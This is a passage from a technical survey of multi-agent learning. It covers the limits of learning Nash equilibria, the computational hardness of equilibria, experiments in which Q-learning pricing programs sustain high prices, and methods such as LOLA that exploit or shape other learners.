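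In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis and colleagues constructed a game in which no dynamics converge to the set of Nash equilibria, even if learning is coupled, meaning that every player's movement depends on everybody's payoffs. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the equilibria of this game form a closed loop.

The theorem is limited in two ways. First, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that its three-by-three game is degenerate, meaning that some mixed strategy has more best responses than the number of actions it uses. This requires a numerical coincidence that almost all games lack. Second, the theorem uses a strong definition of convergence, under which a single measure of progress must improve along every path and have the same value at all connected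 equilibria. Without both conditions, a trivial solution is to pick one equilibrium and have everybody move straight towards it.

That solution shifts the difficulty to computing each step. If we could quickly compute the direction of movement at one point, we could extend it into a line and search that line for the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues prove that this search is easy, so the steps can be easy to compute only if finding Nash equilibria is easy in general. They conjecture that the same is true of all dynamics that converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, but this remains open.

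### An equilibrium that is easy to compute but not to learn

These results mostly concern the players' current strategies. Averages over time converge more easily, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for many learners even the averages fail to converge to Nash equilibrium. They study correlated equilibria in which each player has some fixed action that would earn at least as much as following the recommendations, so the recommendations have no value as information. Every Nash equilibrium has this property. With two players, a computer can find such an equilibrium efficiently by solving one linear program for each pair of fixed actions.

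Learners can fail to reach these equilibria because they perform too well. Hartline and colleagues explain this with a learner that faces a changing environment and has the following payoffs.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 500 rounds and state 2 for the next 500, and the learner always keeps its swap regret at zero. Because state 1 might continue, the learner has to play action 1 for the first 500 rounds, which earns it 250. In state 2 it can play action 1 at most 250 more times, since beyond that, replacing action 1 with action 3 would have earned more. It cannot play action 3, because action 2 would have earned more. It therefore plays action 2 at least 250 times and earns at least 250 in total, while no fixed action earns more than 0. In a Nash equilibrium, no player earns more than its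 best fixed action would, so this play is far from any Nash equilibrium.

In the full proof, another learner replaces the changing environment. This learner has two actions with almost equal payoffs and drifts slowly from the worse to the better, as multiplicative weights and gradient ascent both do. The payoff difference has to be small enough for the drift to last the whole run, so a longer run requires a different game. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learners stay away from equilibrium forever in any one game. It also doesn't cover rules that change strategy abruptly, such as the blind search above.

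### The cost of computing an equilibrium

If each step of a learning rule were easy to compute and the rule reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, a computer could find the equilibrium by simulating the learners. Equilibria that are hard to compute are therefore also slow to learn. A linear program can efficiently find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game, but finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method for finding one.

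Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only a little. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the Nash gap is at most 1, and the best efficient method for two players guarantees a gap of about 0.31, according to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. They prove that for any fixed gap below 1, there is a number of players at which no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that gap in polynomial time. This holds even for a gap of 0.99, which is close to the worst possible.

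This result assumes PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that the central problem in PPAD takes roughly exponential time. Preprints from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT, which would refute a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues note that speed-ups of this size do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH.

OpenAI has also announced a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. As *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains, the conjecture is that finding consistent values for a certain type of circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a fixed fraction of its gates may fail.

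### Extra difficulties in Markov games

In Markov games, coarse correlated equilibria can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria. A policy is stationary if it depends on the current state and not on the time. In 2023 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in discounted games with two players who take turns. The result relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture for the ordinary definition of this equilibrium, but not for a stricter one. If policies can change over time, learners who share random numbers can find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently.

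Without shared random numbers, even getting from low regret to an equilibrium is difficult in a Markov game. A learner in a matrix game can evaluate an alternative action by recomputing its payoff in each round, but an alternative policy in a Markov game leads to different states, where the outcome depends on the other players' changing policies. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves, assuming PPAD-ETH, that independent learners cannot always reach an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

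They also give an algorithm that does converge, with an error of order 1/T^(3/(3H+1)) after T episodes of H steps. Ignoring other factors, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22 one-step episodes or about 20 billion ten-step episodes. Discounting improves the bound to one between polynomial and exponential, because the learners can ignore rewards far in the future.

Garrido-Merchán cites a 2005 proof by Zinkevich and colleagues that two small turn-taking games can have identical Q-values at equilibrium but different stationary equilibria. An algorithm that derives its policy from Q-values alone, as Q-learners do, must therefore fail to reach a stationary equilibrium in at least one of them.

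The timing of recommendations also matters. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a player who can take 1.25 now or continue to a second stage, where a coin toss decides whether the player gets 2 or 1. Continuing is worth 1.5 on average. But if the mediator reveals the whole plan at the start, the player will continue when the plan gives 2 and take the 1.25 when it gives 1. The paper's algorithm avoids this by making every recommendation at a given stage worth about the same to the player who receives it. The algorithm is efficient for a fixed number of players and a fixed time horizon, but it computes the equilibrium centrally, so it does not describe independent learners.

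### Games in which learning reaches Nash equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium as their average regret approaches zero. Suppose each player's average regret is at most R and the row player's average payoff is v. The row player could then get at most v + R against the column player's average policy, and the column player could push the row player's payoff no lower than v − R against the row player's average policy. The players' gains from deviating from their average policies therefore add up to at most 2R. Their current policies may still cycle unless they use look-ahead or regularisation.

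The argument doesn't extend to three-player zero-sum games, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a third player who absorbs the other two's total gain or loss, and the difficulties of the two-player game remain. The argument does extend to larger groups if each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player games with other members and everyone's payoffs add up to zero.

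In a potential game, whenever one player switches actions, a single function Φ changes by exactly that player's gain. If players switch one at a time, and only when doing so raises their own payoff, Φ rises with every switch. There are finitely many joint actions, so the players must end at a pure Nash equilibrium. They may never reach one if they switch at the same time. In the stag hunt, if one hunter chooses stag and the other hare, and both then best-respond simultaneously, they swap actions and can keep doing so forever. Even when players switch one at a time, reaching an equilibrium in a large congestion game can take exponentially many switches.

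A game is strictly monotone if (x − x′) · (F(x′) − F(x)) is positive for any two different joint choices x and x′, where F(x) lists each player's payoff gradient with respect to its own choice. If payoffs are concave and choices are bounded, such a game has a unique equilibrium, and gradient steps of a suitable size converge to it.

The two-firm market from the previous section meets this condition. If both firms start at 6 units and follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, they move to 5.4 and then 4.98, and the distance from the Nash output of 4 shrinks by 30% per step. Firms that copied each other moved away from the Nash output, from 4 units to 6. In the game with payoffs xy and −xy, the expression is zero, which is why gradient steps do not approach the equilibrium.

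### Faster convergence to the weaker equilibrium

Against arbitrary opponents, any learner's total regret can grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. Learners in self-play can do better because their opponents change gradually and somewhat predictably. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*, prove that each player's total regret can stay below a constant, however long they play. This holds in every finite matrix game if all players use the same algorithm and see the payoffs of all their actions. The best comparable earlier bounds grew with log T.

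Simple optimistic methods predict that the next payoffs will equal the last ones. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also extrapolates from earlier changes in payoffs, and uses moving averages to keep the extrapolation from amplifying oscillations. With this algorithm, the average regret and the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium both shrink in proportion to 1/T.

For N players, the constant includes the factor (N + 1)²¹, which is about 10 billion for two players, although Liu and colleagues did not try to reduce it. The proof therefore establishes how regret depends on time, but not that learning is fast in practice. It also doesn't show that learners get closer to Nash equilibrium in games where low regret does not lead there.

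### Which equilibrium learners reach

A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so a proof that learners converge does not show that they do well. In the stag hunt from the opening section, players get 4 each if they hunt stag together, 3 for hunting hare, and 1 for hunting stag alone. It is an equilibrium for everyone to hunt stag, and another for everyone to hunt hare.

Under log-linear learning, one randomly chosen hunter reconsiders at a time. That hunter picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), given what the other is doing. Mistakes are rarer when the inverse temperature β is higher. The stag hunt is a potential game whose potential Φ is −1 if both hunt stag, 0 if both hunt hare, and −2 if they choose differently. In the long run, the hunters spend time at each joint action in proportion to exp(βΦ).

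At β = 2 these weights are 0.135 for joint stag, 1 for joint hare and 0.018 for each of the two mismatches. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the middle row of the table.

| Inverse temperature β | Both hunt the stag | Both hunt hare | Different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% | Almost 0% |

As mistakes become rarer, play concentrates on joint hare, the equilibrium with the lower payoff, because it is harder to leave by mistake. A hunter who deviates from joint hare loses 2, while one who deviates from joint stag loses 1. Joint hare is therefore the stochastically stable equilibrium. Different payoffs would change this result, and a learning rule that gives little weight to a partner's early mistakes might, but more data or a larger network would not.

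These are long-run shares, and a training run may be too short to reach them. At β = 10, hunters who start at the stag equilibrium take about 44,000 revisions on average to leave it, while those who start at the hare equilibrium take almost a billion. A run of 10,000 revisions would therefore probably end at the equilibrium where it started.

### What an equilibrium assumption can rest on

A model that assumes equilibrium needs to specify which kind, and whether the equilibrium describes the agents' current policies, their policies averaged over time, or the record of their joint play.

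| Class of game | Assumption that learning can support | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Nash equilibrium in average policies | Current policies need look-ahead or regularisation |
| Potential | Pure Nash equilibrium in current actions | Players switch one at a time; may be slow; noise can favour a worse equilibrium |
| Strictly monotone | The unique Nash equilibrium in current choices | Suitable gradient steps |
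| Other matrix games | Coarse correlated equilibrium in the joint record, or correlated equilibrium if swap regret vanishes | Reproducing it can require a shared signal |
| General Markov games | Coarse correlated equilibrium with policies that change over time | Efficient methods use shared randomness; independent learners can be very slow |

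## Q-learners in pricing games and repeated dilemmas

Most of the convergence results above do not account for retaliation. When players meet repeatedly and remember past play, they can punish a defection in later rounds, so the same game can have both competitive and cooperative equilibria. No general theorem establishes which equilibrium independent Q-learners will reach, or whether they will converge at all. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations, most often of firms that set prices.

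Economists call it collusion when firms keep prices high because a firm that cut its price would lose more from its rivals' reaction than it gained from the cut. Programs that learned to keep prices high for this reason would behave much like the rational players of game theory, unlike programs that charged high prices because they had failed to find a better option.

### The standard experiment

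Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm's sales are

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be 1.47 and each would earn 0.223. A cartel would charge 1.92, and each firm would earn 0.337.

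Each firm's Q-learning program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92. Its state is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 states with 15 actions each, or 3,375 values to estimate. The discount factor is 0.95. The program picks prices at random at first, and the rate of random choices decays exponentially. The programs are not given the demand formula and cannot communicate.

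Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223),

which is 0 at the one-round equilibrium and 1 for a perfect cartel. Firms that picked among the 15 prices at random would already score about 0.5, so a positive gain is not in itself a sign of skill. The learned policies scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration speed. In the setting that the paper examines most closely, the average was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

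To find out why the prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning, forced one firm to cut its price for one period, and traced what both programs did next. If both firms charge 1.78, a firm that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 10% more in that period. In the next period the rival cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the first firm keeps its price low too. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, all future profit is worth about 20 periods of current profit, so the initial gain adds only 0.5% to the total, and the price war leaves the firm 3% to 4% worse off overall. More than 95% of the price cuts were unprofitable.

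The programs also came close to an equilibrium. In about half of the runs, each program's policy was an exact best response to the other's in the states they reached. On average, a program could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best response. The policies were rarely optimal in states the programs did not normally reach.

The prices and the reactions to a price cut varied from run to run, so each pair of agents had arrived at its own convention. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues, described in the opening section, that pricing agents from separate runs could do badly when paired with each other.

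### High prices without punishment

Two learners can also end up with high prices when neither can retaliate. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, explain how this happens when the learners have no memory and choose between a high and a low price, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In an example with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both learners ignore the future and use a step size of 0.1. Each starts with an estimate of 2 for cooperation (the high price) and 2.05 for defection. Both defect and earn 1, which lowers their estimates for defection to 1.945. Neither cooperated, so their estimates for cooperation are still 2. Both therefore switch to cooperation, earn 3, and raise that estimate to 2.1. They keep cooperating until random trials of defection, which pay 5, make defection look better again.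 The learners spend much of their time cooperating because their estimates move together, although a player who always defected would do better against either of them.

High prices can also result from too little exploration, if a program rarely tries a lower price and never learns how profitable it would be. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports high prices without punishment. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular reinforcement learning method, reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods in the same market, but its policies charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut them at no risk.

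Several tests help to distinguish these cases from learned punishment.

| Test | If punishment keeps prices high | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the memory of past prices | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Make the programs ignore future profit | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Force a price cut | The cut loses money overall | The cut makes money |
| Compute a best response to the frozen rival | It earns little or nothing extra | It earns clearly more |

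Calvano and colleagues' programs did well on all four. Their profit gain was small when they had no memory, and it fell as they gave less weight to the future, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. A gain of up to 12% can arise simply because the exact equilibrium price is not among the 15 available. By contrast, in an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which firms chose quantities, the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that those programs had failed to optimise.

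The reaction to a price cut is weaker evidence of punishment if nobody checks whether the cut was profitable. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Epivent and Lambin, who found that Q-learners also lower their prices after a rival raises its price, even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive price. A fall and recovery in prices may therefore just be how the policies return to their usual prices after any disturbance. This is harder to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that, after a small forced cut, both firms went below the cut price before their prices recovered.

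### When the firms do not move together

In the standard experiment, both firms change their prices at the same time, which real sellers seldom do. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each program update at random times. When one updated, the other also updated with probability q, so q = 1 reproduces the standard experiment and q = 0 makes the timing independent.

For programs without memory, independent timing removed the high prices almost entirely. The example above shows why. A learner that switches to cooperation while the other is still defecting earns 0, lowers its estimate for cooperation from 2 to 1.8, and goes back to defecting. In one run, Conjeaud and colleagues let two such learners update together 100,000 times, and the learners alternated between phases of cooperation and defection. When the researchers then made the timing independent, the learners mostly defected.

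The results for programs with memory depended on what the programs could observe. If they saw the rival's current price, profits stayed high and the programs reacted consistently to price cuts, even at q = 0. If they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, the profit gain at low q was barely above that of random play. These results rest on ten runs for each value of q. The test for punishment compared the reactions of trained and untrained programs, and did not measure whether a price cut was profitable.

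Conjeaud and colleagues connect the result to two fuel markets. Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and most studies they cite found higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made prices more transparent without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The comparison fits their simulations, although the markets differ in other ways.

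### When exploration never stops

Calvano and colleagues' programs eventually stop exploring, and critics such as Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent cooperation to this. A firm whose market keeps changing would need to continue exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore kept both exploration and the step size constant. Such learners never settle permanently on a strategy, so the measure of cooperation is the share of time they spend on cooperative strategies.

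In the repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player remembers one round, mutual cooperation can last in only one equilibrium, in which both players use the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. A player with this strategy cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. If one player defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which equilibrium will dominate by asking which one random fluctuations are less likely to upset. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Leave exploration aside for a moment. If both players always defect, one cooperative move costs P − S. If both use win-stay, lose-shift, one defection gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round. With discount factor δ, its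 net cost is δ(R − P) − (T − R). The larger the cost of a wrong move, the further apart the estimates of the two actions are, and the less likely it is that a run of luck reverses their order. Cooperation should therefore dominate if

δ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1.5, which no discount factor can reach. The theory therefore predicts defection in the most commonly studied version of the game. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the threshold is 0.25. It rises to 0.31 under the full formula, which accounts for exploration, when the players choose at random in 10% of rounds.

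Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions with the macro F1 measure, which is 1 for perfect classification and at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer. The formula scored about 0.91 at predicting whether cooperative strategies took up most of the time. It was better at predicting whether mutual defection filled most rounds (about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation did (0.6 to 0.7). Near the threshold, and in the region where the formula predicts cooperation, the players often made different choices, taking turns exploiting each other.

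Cooperation can thus continue after the exploration schedule ends, although critics attributed it to that schedule. But the runs were very long, and Meylahn and Schäfer do not call the result collusion, because firms would also need a reason to use these learners.

### Faster learning and the petrol stations

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, learning took about 850,000 periods at typical settings. If prices changed every hour, that would take about 97 years. Q-learning is slow partly because each observation changes only one of the algorithm's 3,375 value estimates.

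Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, which uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. An observation about one price also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the program learns where to explore. Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each. If prices were set hourly, each simulation would cover nearly six years.

The programs learned faster but colluded less. Their average profit gain was about 30%, which is less than random pricing would yield, and individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%. Frick then forced each program in turn to undercut its rival for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, compared with 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At competitive prices, undercutting is unprofitable even without punishment, so an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment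 only in runs where prices were high. Where the cut was unprofitable, the rival responded with a low price for one period and then gradually returned to its old price. Where it was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent of average profit over the next 100 periods.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Frick summarises the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023) found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, while a station that adopted one alone saw no significant change. If the algorithms were simply better at setting prices, they should have helped a station whether or not its neighbours used them.

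The rise took about two years, which is some 17,500 periods because prices changed roughly every hour. That is far fewer than Q-learning needed in the simulations and about a third of Frick's 50,000. The stations' programs probably did not learn to collude from scratch by the method that Calvano and colleagues studied. They may have used faster methods, started from past data or followed rules that people wrote. Frick considers it an open question whether trial-and-error learning describes what happened.

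### Would a firm choose such a program?

All these simulations fix the learning rule in advance. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, objected that this leaves out a decision that rational firms would make. They examined the inner workings of Q-learning and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the 2026 version, they conclude that Q-learners find collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to the firm's own objective. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 500 periods away has less than a hundred-billionth of the weight of one today, and Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach these equilibria. A firm that discounted future profits at the same rate as its program would therefore never accept the cost of training it.

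They also point out that both firms must use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and must start at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule they tried earned more against the Q-learner. They think so much coordination would suggest an explicit cartel agreement, which competition law already forbids.

Frick accepts that firms first choose an algorithm and studies what happens after that choice. Den Boer and colleagues had themselves shown that the choice can be rational if firms are patient or the programs learn quickly. Frick's programs maximise average profit over an unlimited future, so a learning phase of any finite length has no weight. This avoids the problem with the discount factor, but it also assumes away the profit firms lose during learning, which is a large part of the objection.

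In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) modeled the choice of learning parameters as a game between two designers. Each designer picks a step size, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, with ten possible values for each. The two Q-learners then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each designer's payoff is the average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning. Prices run from 0 to 6, and the cheaper firm gets every customer. At the monopoly price of 3, the firms share a profit of 9, while a firm that undercuts to 2 gets 8 for itself. The researchers simulated all one million pairs of designs, 40 times each.

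They found one symmetric equilibrium, in which each designer chooses a step size of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, so each program sets a random price more than a quarter of the time. Prices are erratic and on average only slightly above the competitive level. In the pairs of designs with the highest profits, one program explores a lot, and the other, which is more cautious, earns more by exploiting it. No designer would choose the program that explores a lot without an agreement to share the proceeds.

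Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to coordinate, and that fading exploration is not a best response. However, the designs they describe all have fixed exploration rates, so the simulation does not directly test a fading schedule against them. Coordination may also arise without contact between the firms if both buy their software from the same supplier.

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model to show that firms may choose slow learning without any agreement. Two firms play a prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price. Their programs follow the payoff gradient and always end at the low price. Each firm chooses only how fast its program learns, to maximize its discounted profit along the way.

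With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a firm always does better with a faster program. Undercutting gains 2 against a high price and 1 against a low one. As one firm's price falls, the other has less to gain from following, so its program slows down and stays exploitable for longer. If speed has no upper limit, there is no equilibrium, because each firm would always prefer a faster program.

The effect reverses with payoffs of 9, 8, −1 and −3. Undercutting now gains 1 against a high price and 2 against a low one, so a firm that switches to the low price quickly also makes its rival switch faster. Suppose both programs start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's speed is 1. The rival's probability of charging the high price falls at a rate of 0.55 at first, and at a rate of 1 once the firm always charges the low price. With a discount rate of 1, the firm's best speed is about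 0.91, slightly below its rival's. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for a range of such payoffs, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium. Prices then stay high for longer, even though neither program can punish undercutting.

### People who may hand over their prices

In practice, people decide whether to use a pricing program, and they may overrule it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in a laboratory with 300 participants. Pairs played five repeated pricing games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round. Customers bought from the cheaper firm and paid at most 4.

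The program had learned its strategy by Q-learning in simulations and no longer updated it. It used a version of win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. A person who also charged 4 would earn 120 per round. Undercutting at 3 would earn 180, but the program would charge 1 in the next round, and matching that price would earn only 30. The person would therefore get 210 over the two rounds instead of 240. The participants knew how the program had performed in an earlier experiment and had practised against it.

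A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand their pricing to a program for a whole game, and the rest could ask the program for recommendations and overrule them. Between 45% and 86% of those with access used the program, depending on the group and the game. The share was 29 percentage points higher on average among participants who could overrule the program, and it fell over time in both groups.

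In the first game, the average market price was 2.52 among participants without the program. It was 0.64 higher among those who could hand their pricing over to the program and 0.43 lower among those who could get recommendations from it. By the fifth game, participants without the program had learned to keep prices up, and their average had risen to 3.12. The average was 0.40 below that among participants who could hand over their pricing and 0.90 below it among those who could get recommendations.

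Whenever both participants let a program set their prices, the price was 4 in every round. After the first game, both did so in only about a quarter of the markets in that group. About half the markets paired a program with a person, and many people undercut the program even though this lowered their own earnings. The price could then return to 4 only if the person charged exactly 1 in the same round as the program. The programs that this program had trained with had learned to do this, but many people had not, and the program kept charging 1 until they did.

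## Learners that exploit or shape other learners

The Q-learners in the pricing simulations treated their rivals as part of the environment. A player who knows that an opponent is learning can instead choose moves to influence what the opponent learns.

### Playing against a no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a repeated matrix game between a learner whose average regret approaches zero and an optimiser, an opponent who knows the game and plans ahead. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn per round by committing to a mixed strategy before the learner picks a best response, if the learner breaks ties in the optimiser's favour. This value is never below the optimiser's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and is often above it. In the two-firm market from the section on copying, a firm that commits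 to producing 6 units earns 18 when its rival plays its best response of 3, while each firm earns 16 in the Nash equilibrium.

The optimiser can secure almost this much by playing the same mixed strategy in every round. Each action that is not a best response then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a learner with vanishing average regret can take such actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. If two actions tie, the optimiser shifts its mixture slightly to make its preferred reply strictly better. This is always possible if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated here if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimiser can play. The guarantee can fail with several learners, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two.

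The optimiser can do much better against some learners. The following game is adapted from Deng and colleagues' proof, with the optimiser's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 whenever it plays Bottom against Mid. If it mixes evenly, Right is a best response and the optimiser averages 0. No commitment earns more, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

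Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights and several other popular no-regret rules behave much like this. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, which builds up a total of 50. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total is back to zero and the learner moves to Right, whose total is still zero. Mid would earn 1 per round after the switch, but its total is −500 by then and reaches zero only at the end. The optimiser collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

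The learner earned 50, lost 50 and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. No fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right.

A learner without swap regret can't be exploited this way. Across the rounds where it plays a given action, that action must be nearly a best response to the optimiser's average mixture, so the optimiser averages at most about its Stackelberg value in those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that the same limit holds against any no-regret learner in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions.

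In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's best response to any commitment by the optimiser is to defect, so the optimiser gains nothing from a learner that only compares single moves. It may gain if the learner adjusts a policy for the repeated game, because it can then teach the learner that cooperation brings higher rewards.

### Shaping the partner's next update

Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation then pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Player 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Player 1 answers cooperation with cooperation with probability x, and always answers defection with defection. At x = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and at x = 0 player 1 always defects. Over a long game, player 1 cooperates in a share xy of the rounds, so the average payoffs are

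V₁ = 2y − xy and V₂ = 2xy − y.

In this literature, a naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats the other player's policy as fixed. The derivative of V₂ with respect to y is 2x − 1, so a naive player 2 learns to cooperate if x is above one half and to defect if it is below. The derivative of V₁ with respect to x is −y, so a naive player 1 keeps lowering x. Once x falls below one half, player 2 learns to defect as well.

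Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method (LOLA) in which player 1 instead considers its payoff after the partner's next naive step, Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y, where η is the partner's step size. If the step is small, this payoff is approximately V₁ + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y. Its derivative with respect to x is

∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y × ∂V₁/∂y + Δy × ∂²V₁/∂x∂y.

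The first term, ∂V₁/∂x, is the naive gradient. The middle term is the effect of x on V₁ through the partner's learning. Its factor η × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is how much a change in x alters the partner's next step, and ∂V₁/∂y is how much a change in y alters V₁. Foerster and colleagues dropped the last term to focus on the middle one, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) later found that keeping it matters for stability.

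At x = y = 0.5 with η = 0.2, the naive gradient is −0.5 and the shaping term is 0.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.6. Their sum is 0.1, so a LOLA learner raises x where a naive learner would lower it. The same formula applies to many parameters, using vectors and a matrix of mixed derivatives.

In the LOLA experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The experiments subtracted 2 from each payoff above, and the figures here add it back. At the end of 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged 0.94 per round, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02. A further experiment paired different learning rules, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its partner uses LOLA. The row player's payoff comes first.

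| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| LOLA | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.86, 0.83 |

If two designers each chose one of these rules, as firms choose pricing programs, LOLA would be the best response to both a naive learner and another LOLA learner. But the table covers only rules that follow gradients, and a later method learned to exploit LOLA.

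LOLA also needs to know the partner's parameters and payoffs. In the Coin Game, two agents, each with its own colour, move around a grid collecting coins. Each agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin matching its own colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

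### Two shapers who each expect the other to give way

A LOLA learner models its partner as naive, which is wrong if the partner is also a LOLA learner. Suppose two players choose amounts a and b, and each earns twice its own amount minus the square of the total. When the total is 1, neither gains by changing its amount, and with equal shares both earn 0. At that point, a LOLA learner with η = 0.1 still raises its amount because it expects the partner to cut back in response. Its shaping term is 0.1 × (−2) × (−2) = 0.4. When both players are LOLA learners, both raise their amounts instead of cutting back, and the total settles at 1.25, where each earns −0.31.

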